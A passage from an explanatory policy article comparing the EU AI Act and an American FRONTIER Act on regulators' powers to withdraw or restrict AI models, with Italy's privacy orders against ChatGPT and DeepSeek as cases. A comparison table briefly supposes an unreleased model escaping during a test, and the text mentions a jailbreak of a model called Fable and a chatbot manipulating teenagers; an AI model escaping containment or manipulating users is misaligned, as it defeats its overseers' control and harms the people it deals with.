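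Even if the Act applies, a withdrawal would be the wrong remedy, because it would stop sales in Europe but leave a test in California running. The Commission would need to evaluate the model and then ask for better containment. Its evaluation powers are strong. Under the July regulation, it can demand the model's weights and any access the company's own employees have, and it can make the company switch off logging that could track the testers. That access would probably let testers retrain the model to uncover hidden abilities.

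### What the Act leaves to national governments

Article 2(3) of the Act preserves member states' powers over national security, which the EU treaties make the sole responsibility of each state. The Act also does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. If a company sells the same system to the French army and to the public, the Act still covers the public version.

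The European Commission can still act against security dangers as a product regulator. Systemic risk includes harm to public security, and the Commission lists cyber offence among the risks that providers must address. But it would struggle to withdraw a model merely because a foreign intelligence service might use it to sort intercepted messages.

A national government could restrict the model on that ground under its own law. In July 2025 the Czech government barred public bodies from using DeepSeek's products after a warning from its cybersecurity agency. EU export rules also let a member state require a licence for an unlisted dual-use item for reasons of public security. This power is the nearest European equivalent to the June letter.

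In La Quadrature du Net (2020), a case about phone and internet records, the Court of Justice held that a national-security purpose does not by itself exempt a state from its EU obligations. The court described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. That is narrower than the American term, which is undefined and has covered imported kitchen cabinets. The national-security exclusion still allows 27 governments to reach different conclusions about the same model.

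### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Before the Commission could enforce the AI Act, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, had acted against two chatbots under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The GDPR lets a national authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. To do so, the authority must find a problem with the data, but it can ignore what the model is able to do.

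On March 30, 2023, the Garante ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT also sometimes gave false information about people. A chatbot can't answer a user without processing that user's data, so OpenAI blocked ChatGPT throughout Italy.

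In April the Garante listed its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI published clearer notices, let people object to the use of their data for training, and added an age check. ChatGPT returned on April 28. None of these changes affected the model's abilities. The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company challenged the fine in court.

Because the order rested on privacy grounds, it stopped every use of ChatGPT, including harmless ones, but applied only to Italy and to OpenAI's own processing. Italians could therefore still use Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. They found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered, while more Italians began using tools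 to get round the block.

The Garante had less success with DeepSeek. In January 2025 it asked the Chinese company what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30 the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but the website reportedly stayed accessible. In June Italy's competition authority opened a case about whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false, which suggests that people in Italy could still use the service.

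DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the order, so an Italian company could still download them and run the model on its own computers without sending any data to China. This was a sensible result if the concern was where Italians' data went, but the order would have left most of the problem unaddressed if the concern had been what R1 could help people do.

The AI Act does not prevent more orders like these. Under the July 2026 amendments, the AI Office has sole responsibility for overseeing AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). That includes ChatGPT, but only under the AI Act, so a privacy authority can still act under the GDPR. Because OpenAI now has its European base in Ireland, the Irish authority takes the lead. The Garante could normally act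 alone only in an emergency, and its measures would apply only in Italy and for up to three months.

### Where a market power stops

The AI Act covers a wider range of models and harms than the FRONTIER Act, but its orders have less effect on models outside the European market.

| Case | FRONTIER Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A small firm sells a hacking model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train | Does not cover it | Presumes that it has high-impact capabilities |
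| A model sways an election without injuring anyone or damaging property | Does not treat this as a catastrophic risk | May treat this as a systemic risk |
| An unreleased model escapes during a test | Allows an order against development and internal use | May exclude the model as research |
| A criminal in Brazil uses an American model to attack a hospital in Lyon | Allows an order suspending the model altogether | Allows a withdrawal from the EU, which leaves the criminal's access intact |

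The last case matters most for hacking, because attackers don't need to be in the same country as their victims. If the Commission had withdrawn Fable in June over the jailbreak, a German student in Boston would have kept access, while her sister in Berlin and the security staff of the hospital in Lyon would have lost it. The hospital staff might have used Fable to find the flaws before attackers did. The same order would be much better suited to a danger that depends on where the user is, such as a chatbot that manipulates European teenagers.
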